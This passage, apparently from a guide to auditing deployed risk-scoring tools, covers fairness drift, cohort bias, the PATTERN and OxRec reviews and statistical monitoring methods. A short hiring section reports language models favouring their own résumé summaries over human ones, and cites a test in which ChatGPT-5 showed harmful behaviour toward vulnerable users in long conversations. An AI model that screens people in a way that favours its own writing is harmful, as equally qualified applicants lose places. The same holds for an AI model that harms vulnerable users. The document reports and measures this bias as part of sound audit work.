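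share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

positive predictive value = p × TPR ÷ share flagged

At a base rate of 50 per cent, the tool correctly flags 30 per cent of all defendants and wrongly flags 10 per cent, so 75 per cent of its flags are right. At a base rate of 25 per cent, it correctly flags 15 per cent and wrongly flags 15 per cent, so only half its flags are right. The error rates stay the same because each is calculated only among people with the outcome or only among people without it.

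Suppose a tool gave both groups the same results on every measure at release, and the base rate then falls to 25 per cent in Group A but stays at 50 per cent in Group B. The error rates are still equal across the groups, but the tool now flags 30 per cent of Group A and 40 per cent of Group B. Its flags are right 50 per cent of the time in Group A and 75 per cent of the time in Group B.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that error rates that were equal across groups stay equal under any change in base rates, provided that within each group the mix of inputs stays the same among people with the outcome and among people without it. Under the same assumption, equal shares flagged and equal positive predictive values can both become unequal.

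If a tool has any predictive power and flags equal shares of two groups, those shares stay equal only if the groups' base rates change in a fixed ratio. The hypothetical tool's true and false positive rates are 40 points apart, so each 10-point change in a group's base rate changes the share of that group it flags by 4 points. The shares would therefore stay equal only if both base rates changed by the same number of points, and there is no reason to expect that.

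Positive predictive value, the share of a tool's flags that are right, is most sensitive to changes in the base rate when the outcome is rare. For this tool, it falls from 75 to 67 per cent if the base rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but from 35 to 14 per cent if the base rate falls from 15 to 5 per cent. Because violence is rare, scores that predict it are especially exposed to this kind of drift.

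The first formula also works in reverse. If the share flagged falls to 30 per cent, the new base rate is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 25 per cent. A court that must wait two years for outcomes could use this as an early estimate. But the tool also flags 30 per cent when different people arrive, and in that row of the table the true base rate is 46 per cent. The auditor needs at least a sample of recent outcomes to know whether the estimate applies.

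Asiaee and Aryan created the shifts in their experiments by resampling data, so the experiments can't show how often real drift fits their assumption. The assumption would fail if crime fell mainly among occasional offenders. The people still being arrested would then have longer records, which would make them easier for the tool to identify.

Improving one measure of fairness can worsen another. In a test on artificial data, setting a separate threshold for each group cut the gap between groups in the share flagged from about 11 percentage points to 2, but widened the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15.

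### Scores trained on an earlier generation

The most detailed evidence that predictions of arrest go out of date comes from Chicago. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,057 people whom researchers had followed since the mid-1990s. The older participants were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger ones in the mid-1990s. State records showed whether the police had arrested each person between the ages of 17 and 24.

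Montana and colleagues trained models on the older participants and applied them to the younger ones. One model used six standard risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's caregiver. Another could use any of 35 factors, including details of the neighbourhood.

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted and actual arrest rates agree. The slopes were 0.97 and 0.99 for the older participants, and 0.53 and 0.64 for the younger ones. At a slope of 0.53, people with a predicted 40 per cent chance of arrest have an actual rate of about 21 per cent. Dividing 1 by the slope gives the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual rate.

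| Younger participants | Slope, six factors | Overprediction | Slope, 35 factors | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.53 | 89% | 0.64 | 56% |
| White and other | 0.45 | 122% | 0.56 | 79% |
| Black | 0.60 | 67% | 0.70 | 43% |
| Latino | 0.49 | 104% | 0.62 | 61% |

Both models overpredicted arrest in every group, so the error is separate from racial bias. Montana and colleagues call it cohort bias. The groups are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. If the differences are real, an outdated score also changes the gaps between groups.

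The 35-factor model overstated the chance of arrest by more than half, but its AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.730 to 0.712, which many auditors would accept.

The problem may also affect a court that uses only the ranking. Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger participants and compared the people whom the old and new models ranked in the top quarter for risk. Across eight comparisons, the two top quarters had an average of 53 per cent of their members in common, with a range of 44 to 64 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. When different types of model were trained on the same older participants, the overlap was 65 to 98 per cent, so the choice of method explains little of the difference between the old and new rankings.

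Arrests had become much rarer (label shift), and the relationship between some predictors and arrest had also changed (concept shift), so correcting for the base rate would not have been enough. Having a single caregiver predicted arrest far more strongly in the younger group. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with fewer arrests among the older participants but more among the younger ones. The weights for sex and low self-control hardly changed.

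Several obvious fixes failed to remove the overprediction. Adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 as a predictor of arrests from 19 to 24 reduced it only to 67 and 35 per cent. Leaving out drug arrests, over which police have wide discretion, gave nearly identical results, and extra neighbourhood data did not help.

The participants were a cross-section of young Chicagoans. Courts assess people the police have already arrested, usually over a shorter period, and nobody has yet repeated this test on such a population. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) gives some reason to expect a similar result. In the same data, nearly a third of the difference in arrest rates between the generations came from changes within groups of people with similar arrest histories, overwhelmingly among those with the most arrests.

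The error could also reverse direction. Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two thirds over the period, but many of these trends have since levelled off or turned upwards. A score trained on years when arrests were low would underpredict them if they rose.

Robert Sampson, one of Montana's co-authors, argues in the urban policy journal Vital City that when people grow up matters as well as who they are. People born in the mid-1990s were arrested by age 20 at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. Family income, race, parents' crimes and childhood neighbourhood did not explain the gap. A person's high score therefore partly reflects when earlier cohorts grew up, but judges, employers and landlords may read it as a fact about the person's character. Sampson calls the result a "character trap", in which people treated as criminals lose jobs and social ties and become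 more likely to offend.

The Chicago data support the claim about prediction but do not test the claim about the trap. They are also consistent with a role for individual differences, since sex and self-control predicted arrest about equally well in both generations. Sampson accepts that prediction has a place, but argues that updating alone won't solve the problem and that models also have to allow for changes in what each risk factor predicts. Updating alone would still be progress in some places. New York City, for example, developed a score to predict missed court dates in 2003 and used it unchanged until 2020.

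### Predictions that outlive a bail reform

Courts can also make their own tools out of date. *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 article on bail reform by Koepke and Robinson, uses the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts based on data from before a reform that lowered the risk.

Court reminders are the clearest case. In an experiment in New York City, text messages cut missed hearings by 21 to 26 per cent, depending on the wording. If 40 per cent of a certain group of defendants used to miss court, texts this effective would reduce that to about 30 per cent, but a tool trained before the texts began would still predict 40 per cent.

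Ending money bail could have a similar effect on new offences, because detention itself seems to make people more likely to offend later. Koepke and Robinson cite an estimate that immediately releasing people in Harris County, Texas, whose bail was the minimum of $500 would have meant about 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours by this group.

The table compares the rates that developers of the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool projected in 2012 with the actual rates after the state changed its bail law in May 2013, as percentages for each of the tool's four risk categories.

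| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court, projected | 5 | 15 | 23 | 49 |
| Missed court, Denver 2014 | 5 | 14 | 16 | 23 |
| Missed court, Mesa 2014 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| New offence, projected | 9 | 20 | 31 | 42 |
| New offence, Denver 2014 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| New offence, Mesa 2014 | 11 | 21 | 25 | 28 |

The tool clearly overstated the risk of people in the highest category, but the reform may not be the main reason. In Denver, 20 per cent of that category missed court in 2013, the year the law passed, and 23 per cent did in 2014, so the rate did not fall further once the law had been in force for a full year. Judges may have detained the riskiest people in the category, which would make those they released look safer. Projections from the same cases that developers used to build a tool also tend to exaggerate the differences between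 categories.

Results for the Public Safety Assessment fit the argument a little better. In the top category for missed court dates, the projected rate was 40 per cent and the validation rate was 30 per cent. In the top category for new arrests, the rates were much closer, at 55 and 52 per cent. Reminders would produce this pattern because they affect attendance more than crime, but differences between the places in the two samples would also produce it.

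A stronger test would compare outcomes for people with the same score before and after a reform, both in courts that adopted it and in similar courts that did not. If outcomes improved only where the reform took effect, the reform has made the old predictions out of date.

Koepke and Robinson accept prediction if courts use recent local data and keep comparing forecasts with results. Even a new tool can be outdated when it is introduced. New York City planned to replace its old score with one based on cases from 2009 to 2015, although its citywide supervised release programme began only in March 2016.

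An outcome loop can also hide overprediction. Several studies that Koepke and Robinson cite found that low-risk people do worse under strict conditions of release, so an inflated score can lead to conditions that make it look accurate.

### When using the tool changes the outcome

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove that a tool can lose its measured fairness simply because people start to use it. In their proof, the population stays the same and only the decisions change, which affects the outcomes.

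The last row of the first table shows how. Suppose the tool gives equal results for two groups at release, and the court then offers flagged people a treatment programme that only Group A can easily reach. Rearrests among flagged people in Group A fall from 300 to 200. The group's false positive rate rises from 20 to 33 per cent because the 100 people whom the programme kept from being rearrested are now counted as false positives. Group B's rate stays at 20 per cent, so an auditor would conclude that the tool wrongly flags more people in Group A.

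Mishler and Dalmasso's examples are simulated. In one, a tool predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners, and its predictions are initially equally reliable for a richer and a poorer group. Lenders then approve more applicants from the poorer group whom the tool had predicted would not become homeowners. Many of them buy homes, which makes the tool's negative predictions less reliable for that group, so the tool appears less fair as lenders help more people.

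This result seems to contradict Asiaee and Aryan's, but the two proofs concern different causes of drift.

| Equal between groups at release | If only base rates move | If only the tool's use changes outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Can become unequal | Stays equal |
| Error rates | Stay equal | Can become unequal |
| Positive predictive value | Can become unequal | Can become unequal |

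No measure in the table stays reliable under both causes, so a vendor can't choose one at release and assume it will keep working. An auditor who knows the cause can work out which measures to recalculate.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness against the outcome each person would have had under a fixed baseline, such as release without conditions. If the population is unchanged, using the tool does not affect these measurements. As with selective labels, some of the outcomes are missing, so a court has to estimate them, for example by giving the treatment to only a random share of eligible people. Without such a comparison, the court cannot tell whether rising error rates after deployment mean that the tool is failing or that the court is using it well.

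### Applicants who write with AI

In hiring, applicants can change a tool's inputs directly. A cover letter tailored to the job used to take effort, so it was evidence of interest and ability, but applicants can now produce one in seconds with a language model.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants write tailored letters, and 60 per cent of those 200 would do the job well, compared with 30 per cent of the other 800. Then half of the 800 start using AI to tailor their letters. There are now 600 tailored letters, and only 40 per cent of the applicants who sent them would do the job well. The applicants and the base rate are the same, but a tailored letter is now a much weaker sign that an applicant would do the job well. A ranker trained on the old letters would still give tailoring the same weight.

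There is good evidence from real hiring that this link has weakened. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large platform for short contracts. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less and it no longer predicted completion.

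Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform, which introduced its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply then fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, probably because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent, which could favour established workers over newcomers.

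The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the most able fifth of workers would get 19 per cent fewer jobs and the least able fifth 14 per cent more, but these figures come from a simulated market in which written applications carry no information. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or pay in the months after the tool became available.

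In both studies, people made the hiring decisions. The studies show that an input can lose its meaning within months, but not that any employer's ranking software has become less accurate as a result. An employer can check whether its software has by comparing how well the same input predicts interview results or job performance among people who applied before and after 2023.

Screening with a language model may add a bias towards AI-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new summaries for 2,245 résumés that dated from before language models were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same person. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, the larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82 per cent. This figure is the probability of choosing the model's own summary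 minus the probability of choosing the human one, so 82 per cent means that the model chose its own about 91 times in 100.

Better writing doesn't fully explain this preference. In a smaller test, models chose their own summaries even when human judges thought the original was better. But their preference for their own text over another model's was weaker and inconsistent, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Part of the reason may be that the models favour a polished style that many of them share.

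In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to get a place than equally qualified people with human-written summaries. No real employer took part, and the models, all from 2024 or earlier, were given only the summaries, without the work history or the job advertisement. The experiment therefore gives employers a reason to test for this bias, but its percentages can't be applied to actual hiring.

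If the bias does occur in practice, the shortlist can drift as more applicants adopt the favoured writing tool, and again when the employer switches to a model that favours different writing. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text is an unreliable fix on its own, since it reduced GPT-4o's self-preference only from 82 to 61 per cent, though Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 79 to 30 per cent.

### Unannounced changes in hosted models

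Many employers that screen applicants with a language model use one that runs on a provider's computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers update models, safety rules and infrastructure without changing the address to which customers' software sends text.

The main example in *Test Before You Deploy* is a fall in the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran without editing, from 52 per cent in March 2023 to 10 per cent in June, which the paper says happened "without any version change". But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the original study compared two explicitly different versions. The fall therefore shows that an upgrade can change behaviour a great deal, but not that the provider hid one.

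Chauvin and colleagues looked for hidden changes directly. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and some providers return the highest of these. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. The probabilities always fluctuate a little, so they reported a change only when the averages for two successive days differed far more than usual.

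The study found 37 suspected changes across seven of the ten providers, a rate of a little under one per model per year. None occurred in the 19 OpenAI models monitored, and 34 affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be stable. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't show what changed or whether the change would affect a decision about an applicant. It also works only where the provider returns probabilities, which was the case for 23 per cent of the models available through one large gateway.

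A deployed system's behaviour can change substantially. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated another team's test of how ChatGPT-5 behaves in long conversations with vulnerable users. In August 2025, the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, but in October the balance had reversed. ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times, which makes it less likely that the reversal came from differences in how the two teams ran the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the provider can make the name customers used for ChatGPT-5 refer to a new version.

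None of these studies tested hiring. Name bias reversed between model generations, which shows that a new model can treat applicants differently, but those models were released under different names, so an employer would normally know which one it was using. Nobody has yet documented an unannounced update that changed whom an employer shortlisted.

An employer can look for a change in the model by resubmitting stored applications with the original instruction. It first has to know how often the same version gives different answers to the same application. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent for repeated questions to the same version. Suppose 90 of 1,000 stored decisions have changed since the audit. If two runs on the same day differ on 70 decisions, chance could easily explain the 90 changes. If they differ on only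 28, something has almost certainly changed, and the auditor should count how many applicants in each group went from "yes" to "no" and how many went from "no" to "yes".

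## Monitoring a deployed system and deciding when to correct or withdraw it

An auditor can find out why a system has changed only if its owner kept old cases, scores and outcomes to compare with new ones. Monitoring makes keeping and comparing these records routine. The owner should also decide in advance which results will lead to a correction, because a court or employer that depends on a tool can easily find reasons to keep it running.

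### Fixing a baseline

The baseline records how the system behaved at release. For each group, it gives the number of people assessed, the spread of their scores, the selection rate and, once outcomes are known, the false positive and false negative rates and the positive predictive value. An accompanying version record lists the model, its settings, the threshold and the definition of every input, with the date of each change. For a language model, it also includes the exact prompt.

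Before relying on the baseline, someone has to check that the software calculates what its documentation describes. They can make up records for twenty people, work out their scores by hand from the documented formula and compare them with the software's scores. If the software was wrong on the first day, the baseline contains the error and later comparisons won't reveal it.

After that, the owner compares new results with the baseline as soon as they become available, always split by group.

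| How often | What to compare | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly | Inputs, missing answers and scores | Different people or altered software |
| Monthly | New scores for a stored set of cases | Altered software or settings |
| Monthly or quarterly | Selection rates and overrides | Different people, a new threshold or new habits among staff |
| When each follow-up period ends | Error rates, positive predictive value and calibration | A score that no longer means what it did |

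### Watching scores with the population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) condenses a change in scores or inputs into one number. The auditor sorts the scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band now with the share at release:

PSI = Σ (share now − share at release) × ln(share now ÷ share at release)

| Score band | At release | Now | Difference | ln(now ÷ release) | Product |
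|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The share of people in the high band has grown by half, so if the court detains people in that band, it now detains 50 per cent more of them. Yet the PSI is only 0.06, and a common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The auditor should therefore always report the share above the threshold as well as the PSI.

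The index can also hide opposite changes in two groups. Suppose two equally large groups each start with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of their members in the low, middle and high score bands. Group A's scores rise, so its shares become 35, 30 and 35 per cent, while Group B's scores fall, so its shares become 65, 30 and 5 per cent. The combined shares are still 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so the overall PSI is zero. Calculated separately, it is 0.14 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B.

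Small samples cause false alarms in the population stability index (PSI). With ten score bands and 100 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. The PSI also doesn't change if the same scores start to correspond to different outcomes, so it can't replace a check on outcomes.

### Changes too small to see in a month

An employer can calculate selection rates every month, but the gap between groups varies a lot by chance. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply each month, and a tool shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The standard error of the 10-point gap is:

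√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.030

The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, so the gap is uncertain by about 6 points either way. If the true gap grew to 13 points, the next month's figure could easily be 8 or 18. A comparison between two months is even less certain, because both figures vary.

| Data in each period | Applicants per group | Margin on the gap | Margin on the change between two periods |
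|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 400 | 6.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 3 months | 1,200 | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 12 months | 4,800 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point change, the employer would need about 6,400 applicants per group in each period, or 16 months of data before the change and 16 after. With a very large baseline, about eight months of new data would be enough. If the change came entirely from rejecting more women, the tool would have turned away about 100 extra women in those eight months.

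Changes are even harder to detect in smaller groups. If only 40 of the applicants each month are Black women, the margin of error on the gap between them and 400 men is about 13 points. The employer can combine several months for such a group, but it should report how large a change it could have missed, because "no significant change" means very little when the margin is that wide.

Rerunning stored cases partly solves the problem, because a difference in the results can't come from a new mix of applicants. But it doesn't show whether the tool still suits the people applying now.

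### Checking continuously without false alarms

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests each month's data separately at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. After a few false alarms, staff may stop investigating new ones.

A sequential test lets the auditor check after every case while limiting the total risk of a false alarm. One standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, works like a series of bets.

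Suppose 60 per cent of a court's flags were right at release, and the auditor wants to know if this has fallen to 50 per cent. The auditor starts with the number 1 and updates it whenever the outcome for a flagged person arrives:

- If the flag was right, multiply by 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83.
- If the flag was wrong, multiply by 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25.

The alarm goes off when the number reaches 20. If 60 per cent of flags are still right, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 1, so the number, which starts at 1 and stays positive, keeps an average of 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 and sets off a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor looks.

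If the share of correct flags has fallen to 50 per cent, the alarm sounds after about 150 flagged people on average. If it has fallen only to 55 per cent, the running product of the multipliers hardly grows, and half the time the alarm would take more than about 500 people. The auditor could bet on 55 per cent instead, using multipliers of 0.92 and 1.125, but would need about 580 people on average to detect a fall of that size. So before the test begins, the owner has to choose the smallest decline that matters.

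An auditor who runs ten such tests, one per group, should raise the alarm level from 20 to 200 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. A long period of good results can push the number close to zero, which delays an alarm if accuracy later falls. Restarting the test each year prevents this, but each restart adds a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

Entering outcomes as they arrive can bias the test. A rearrest can be recorded after a week, but a person counts as not rearrested only when the follow-up period ends, so the first high-risk flags will all look correct. Barenstein found a similar mistake in ProPublica's data. The auditor should wait until everyone assessed in a given month has completed the same follow-up period before counting that month's outcomes.

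### Choosing a response

An alarm tells the owner to investigate, and the right correction depends on the cause.

| Response | What it can repair | What it can break or leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the software | A system that doesn't follow its own formula | Changes many scores at once, and one fix can expose another fault |
| Recalibrate | Predictions that are too high or too low across the board | Keeps the ranking, errors included |
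| Move the threshold | Too many or too few flags | Lowers one error rate by raising the other |
| Retrain | Inputs that no longer predict as they did | Can learn from the system's own past decisions, and needs a new audit |
| Withdraw | Harm that comes from the tool | Leaves the decision to people whose errors nobody may have measured |

Recalibration is quick but crude. Suppose a tool gives a 40 per cent risk of rearrest to everyone in a band that contains equal numbers from two groups, but only 20 per cent of those in Group A and 30 per cent of those in Group B are rearrested. Recalibrating changes the score to 25 per cent, which is closer to the truth for both groups but still too high for Group A and too low for Group B. Correcting each group's scores separately would solve this, but the tool would have to use group membership, which the law may forbid. If the court's threshold is 30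 per cent, recalibrating also moves the whole band below it, which changes decisions unless the threshold moves too.

Moving the threshold doesn't require a new model, and the owner can often do it without the vendor, but it won't fix a score that ranks people badly.

Retraining is the main remedy when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, but it requires recent outcomes, which may reflect the old system's decisions. Before switching to the retrained system, the owner should run both versions on the same recent cases and count how many people in each group the new one rates higher or lower.

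Whether withdrawing a tool helps depends on what replaces it. The exploring résumé ranker that Li and colleagues built selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters did, and more of its picks were likely to be hired, so withdrawing a ranker like that could make matters worse. An owner who withdraws a tool can keep calculating its scores without showing them to anyone, and later compare the tool with unaided staff. The staff's decisions are also useful for retraining because the scores didn't influence them.

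There is no agreed rule for when to withdraw a system. A reasonable rule for courts is to stop using a score as soon as there is good evidence that it is wrong for many people and nobody can tell which ones. If the owner can identify those people and correct their scores quickly, that may be enough. Either way, one named person needs the authority to stop the system, and staff need a tested way of working without it.

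### PATTERN: errors found, racial differences left

The American federal prison system is a well-documented example of regular monitoring. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk score for prisoners and a public review of it every year. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has used the score, called PATTERN, since January 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and completed courses, and places people at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Men and women have separate versions, each with one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending.

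A prisoner's risk level affects how soon they can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those rated minimum or low risk on both scales can earn five more.

The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found several kinds of error. The published points table had three wrong entries and one wrong cut-off, and the prisons' own version contained coding errors. Some inputs were also defined differently in the training data than in use. The developers had used age at release, while prison staff entered age at assessment. The developers had also counted people who started a course as having completed it, and each day in a prison factory job as a separate work programme. They had worked to a 210-day deadline, which a government shutdown made tighter.

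When the reviewers corrected the inputs and re-estimated the model, 37 of 60 possible weights changed. About 10.9 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women in prison moved to a different risk level. Among the men, 2,337 moved from low risk to medium or high, and 2,793 moved from medium to low. These 5,130 moves largely cancel out, leaving a net change of 456. The reviewers had also set the new cut-offs to keep the share of people at each level about the same, so a population stability index (PSI) would barely have changed despite the moves between levels.

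Accuracy figures did not reveal the fault either. The faulty version had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, and the *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected version, 1.3. The prisons fixed the points table first but kept the old weights until they adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, more than a year after the first review.

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people who left prison in the year to September 2019. The AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.776. The table shows the results for men on the scale for any reoffending, which the review defines as a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. "Flagged" means medium or high risk.

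| Men | Reoffended | Flagged | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 38% | 19% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50% | 59% | 41% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 39% | 23% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 65% | 41% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 26% | 12% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

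The last column shows that the same score means different risks for different groups. PATTERN overstates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and understates the risk of Native American men. The overstatement for Black men had grown since the earlier reviews, and for Black women it had grown from 6.9 to 7.9 points in a year.

Base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white men. If white men kept their own base rate but had Black men's positive predictive value and false negative rate, the formula from the COMPAS dispute would give them a false positive rate of about 30 per cent, and the gap would be about half its actual size. If both groups instead had white men's positive predictive value and false negative rate, base rates would explain only about a quarter of the gap.

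The National Institute of Justice says its leading concern is that the same score means different things for different groups. It also says, correctly, that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. But the proofs are about the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and don't explain why a score should fail on both. Correcting the score could still be difficult, because calibrating it equally for five groups may require race as an input.

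Correcting only one scale could also have less effect than it seems. PATTERN's violence scale understates the risk of Black men relative to white men by 4.9 points. Prisoners need a low level on both scales to earn the extra credit, so if a correction lowered a Black man's level on one scale, correcting the other might raise his level there and still keep him from earning the credit.

The government has tried two of the responses in the table. Moving the cut-offs on the scale for any reoffending reduced the racial difference in risk levels, but the same score still meant different things for different racial groups. Re-estimating the model with correct data neither worsened nor solved the problem. The prisons are also working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconvictions instead of arrests, which might remove some of the racial difference if it comes from policing.

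The first review put off any test of PATTERN's predictions until the errors were corrected. The next three tested the predictions on people released before PATTERN came into use, using scores that researchers calculated afterwards. These reviews show how well the formula predicts, but not what happened once staff and prisoners started responding to it. The fifth review was to cover releases from October 2019 to September 2020 and be the first to include people with real PATTERN scores, although the pandemic would complicate its results. Anyone judging the tool now would need to look for that review and any later ones.

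The four reviews are also less independent than they might appear. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) presents a test published in an academic journal, but Labrecque and Hester were also the government's consultants for the official reviews.

### OxRec: seven years with the wrong formula

The Dutch probation services started using OxRec in 2018 and ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. It uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the chance of reoffending within one or two years, and the result appears in their advice to prosecutors and courts. Nobody retested it regularly. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found three faults that had been in the software from the start:

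- The formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison were the wrong way round. This made risk estimates too low for prisoners and too high for the others.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison.
- The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the estimates too low for people with such problems.

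The first two faults cancelled each other out for people with short prison terms. The software put them in the wrong category, but the swap then gave them the right formula. Correcting only the swap would give these people the wrong formula, so the owner has to rerun test cases after every repair.

The services had also left out two of the original inputs. Instead of using each person's migration background, the software gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for that input, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the training data. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people with psychosis.

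To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran the intended and the actual calculation on all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs.

| Risk category from the faulty version | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The figure of about 21 per cent comes from the first column. It includes the effect of the missing inputs, so the coding faults alone might account for less. It also counts every combination once, although some are common and others hardly occur. Multiplying it by 43,500 would give about 9,000 wrong categories a year, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

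OxRec's old data are a separate problem. Its weights come from 37,100 Swedish prisoners in custody between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch services also used it for suspects and for people who had never been in prison. In a test on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developer lowered everyone's predictions by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. The AUC was 0.68 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs also differed. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, but the Dutch services also counted volunteering and caring for children.

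The 21 per cent figure compares the faulty software with the formula as intended. It doesn't measure how well the intended formula predicts, which may be badly for Dutch people today. A programmer with a set of test cases can correct the code, but correcting the weights requires retraining on Dutch outcomes. The inspectorate says the services could have used the data they had collected since 2018, though some of the outcomes in that data may reflect decisions that the faulty scores influenced.

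A hand calculation would probably have exposed the swapped formulas before release, because the formula and its weights were public. Monitoring scores against a baseline would not have exposed the error, because the baseline would have contained it too. Checking outcomes could have revealed it if the services had analysed prisoners separately from everyone else.

Staff did not catch the fault either. They saw OxRec's result just before giving their final judgement, which matched its category in 78 per cent of cases. The justice ministry's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice, because that advice rested on human judgement. If staff had recorded their own estimate before seeing the score, the services could at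 least have looked for cases where the score changed their minds.

The inspectorate warned the services in July 2025. They corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the junior justice minister, explains that the services needed time to arrange another way of working. That is a fair reason for some delay, but a fallback prepared in advance would have shortened it.

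During the pause, probation officers still assess risk with a structured questionnaire, and colleagues can check their conclusions. The services intend to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and examining whether using neighbourhood and income as inputs is discriminatory. They had earlier defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, but such a small effect is also a good argument for removing it. In March 2026 the government promised parliament a progress report in the autumn. Whether OxRec has since returned to use is unconfirmed.

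### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems include most software for ranking job applicants and AI systems that help the authorities assess a person's risk of offending. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires the employer or public body that uses the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the system may pose a serious enough risk, the user must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 20 requires a provider whose system breaks the rules to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

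Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

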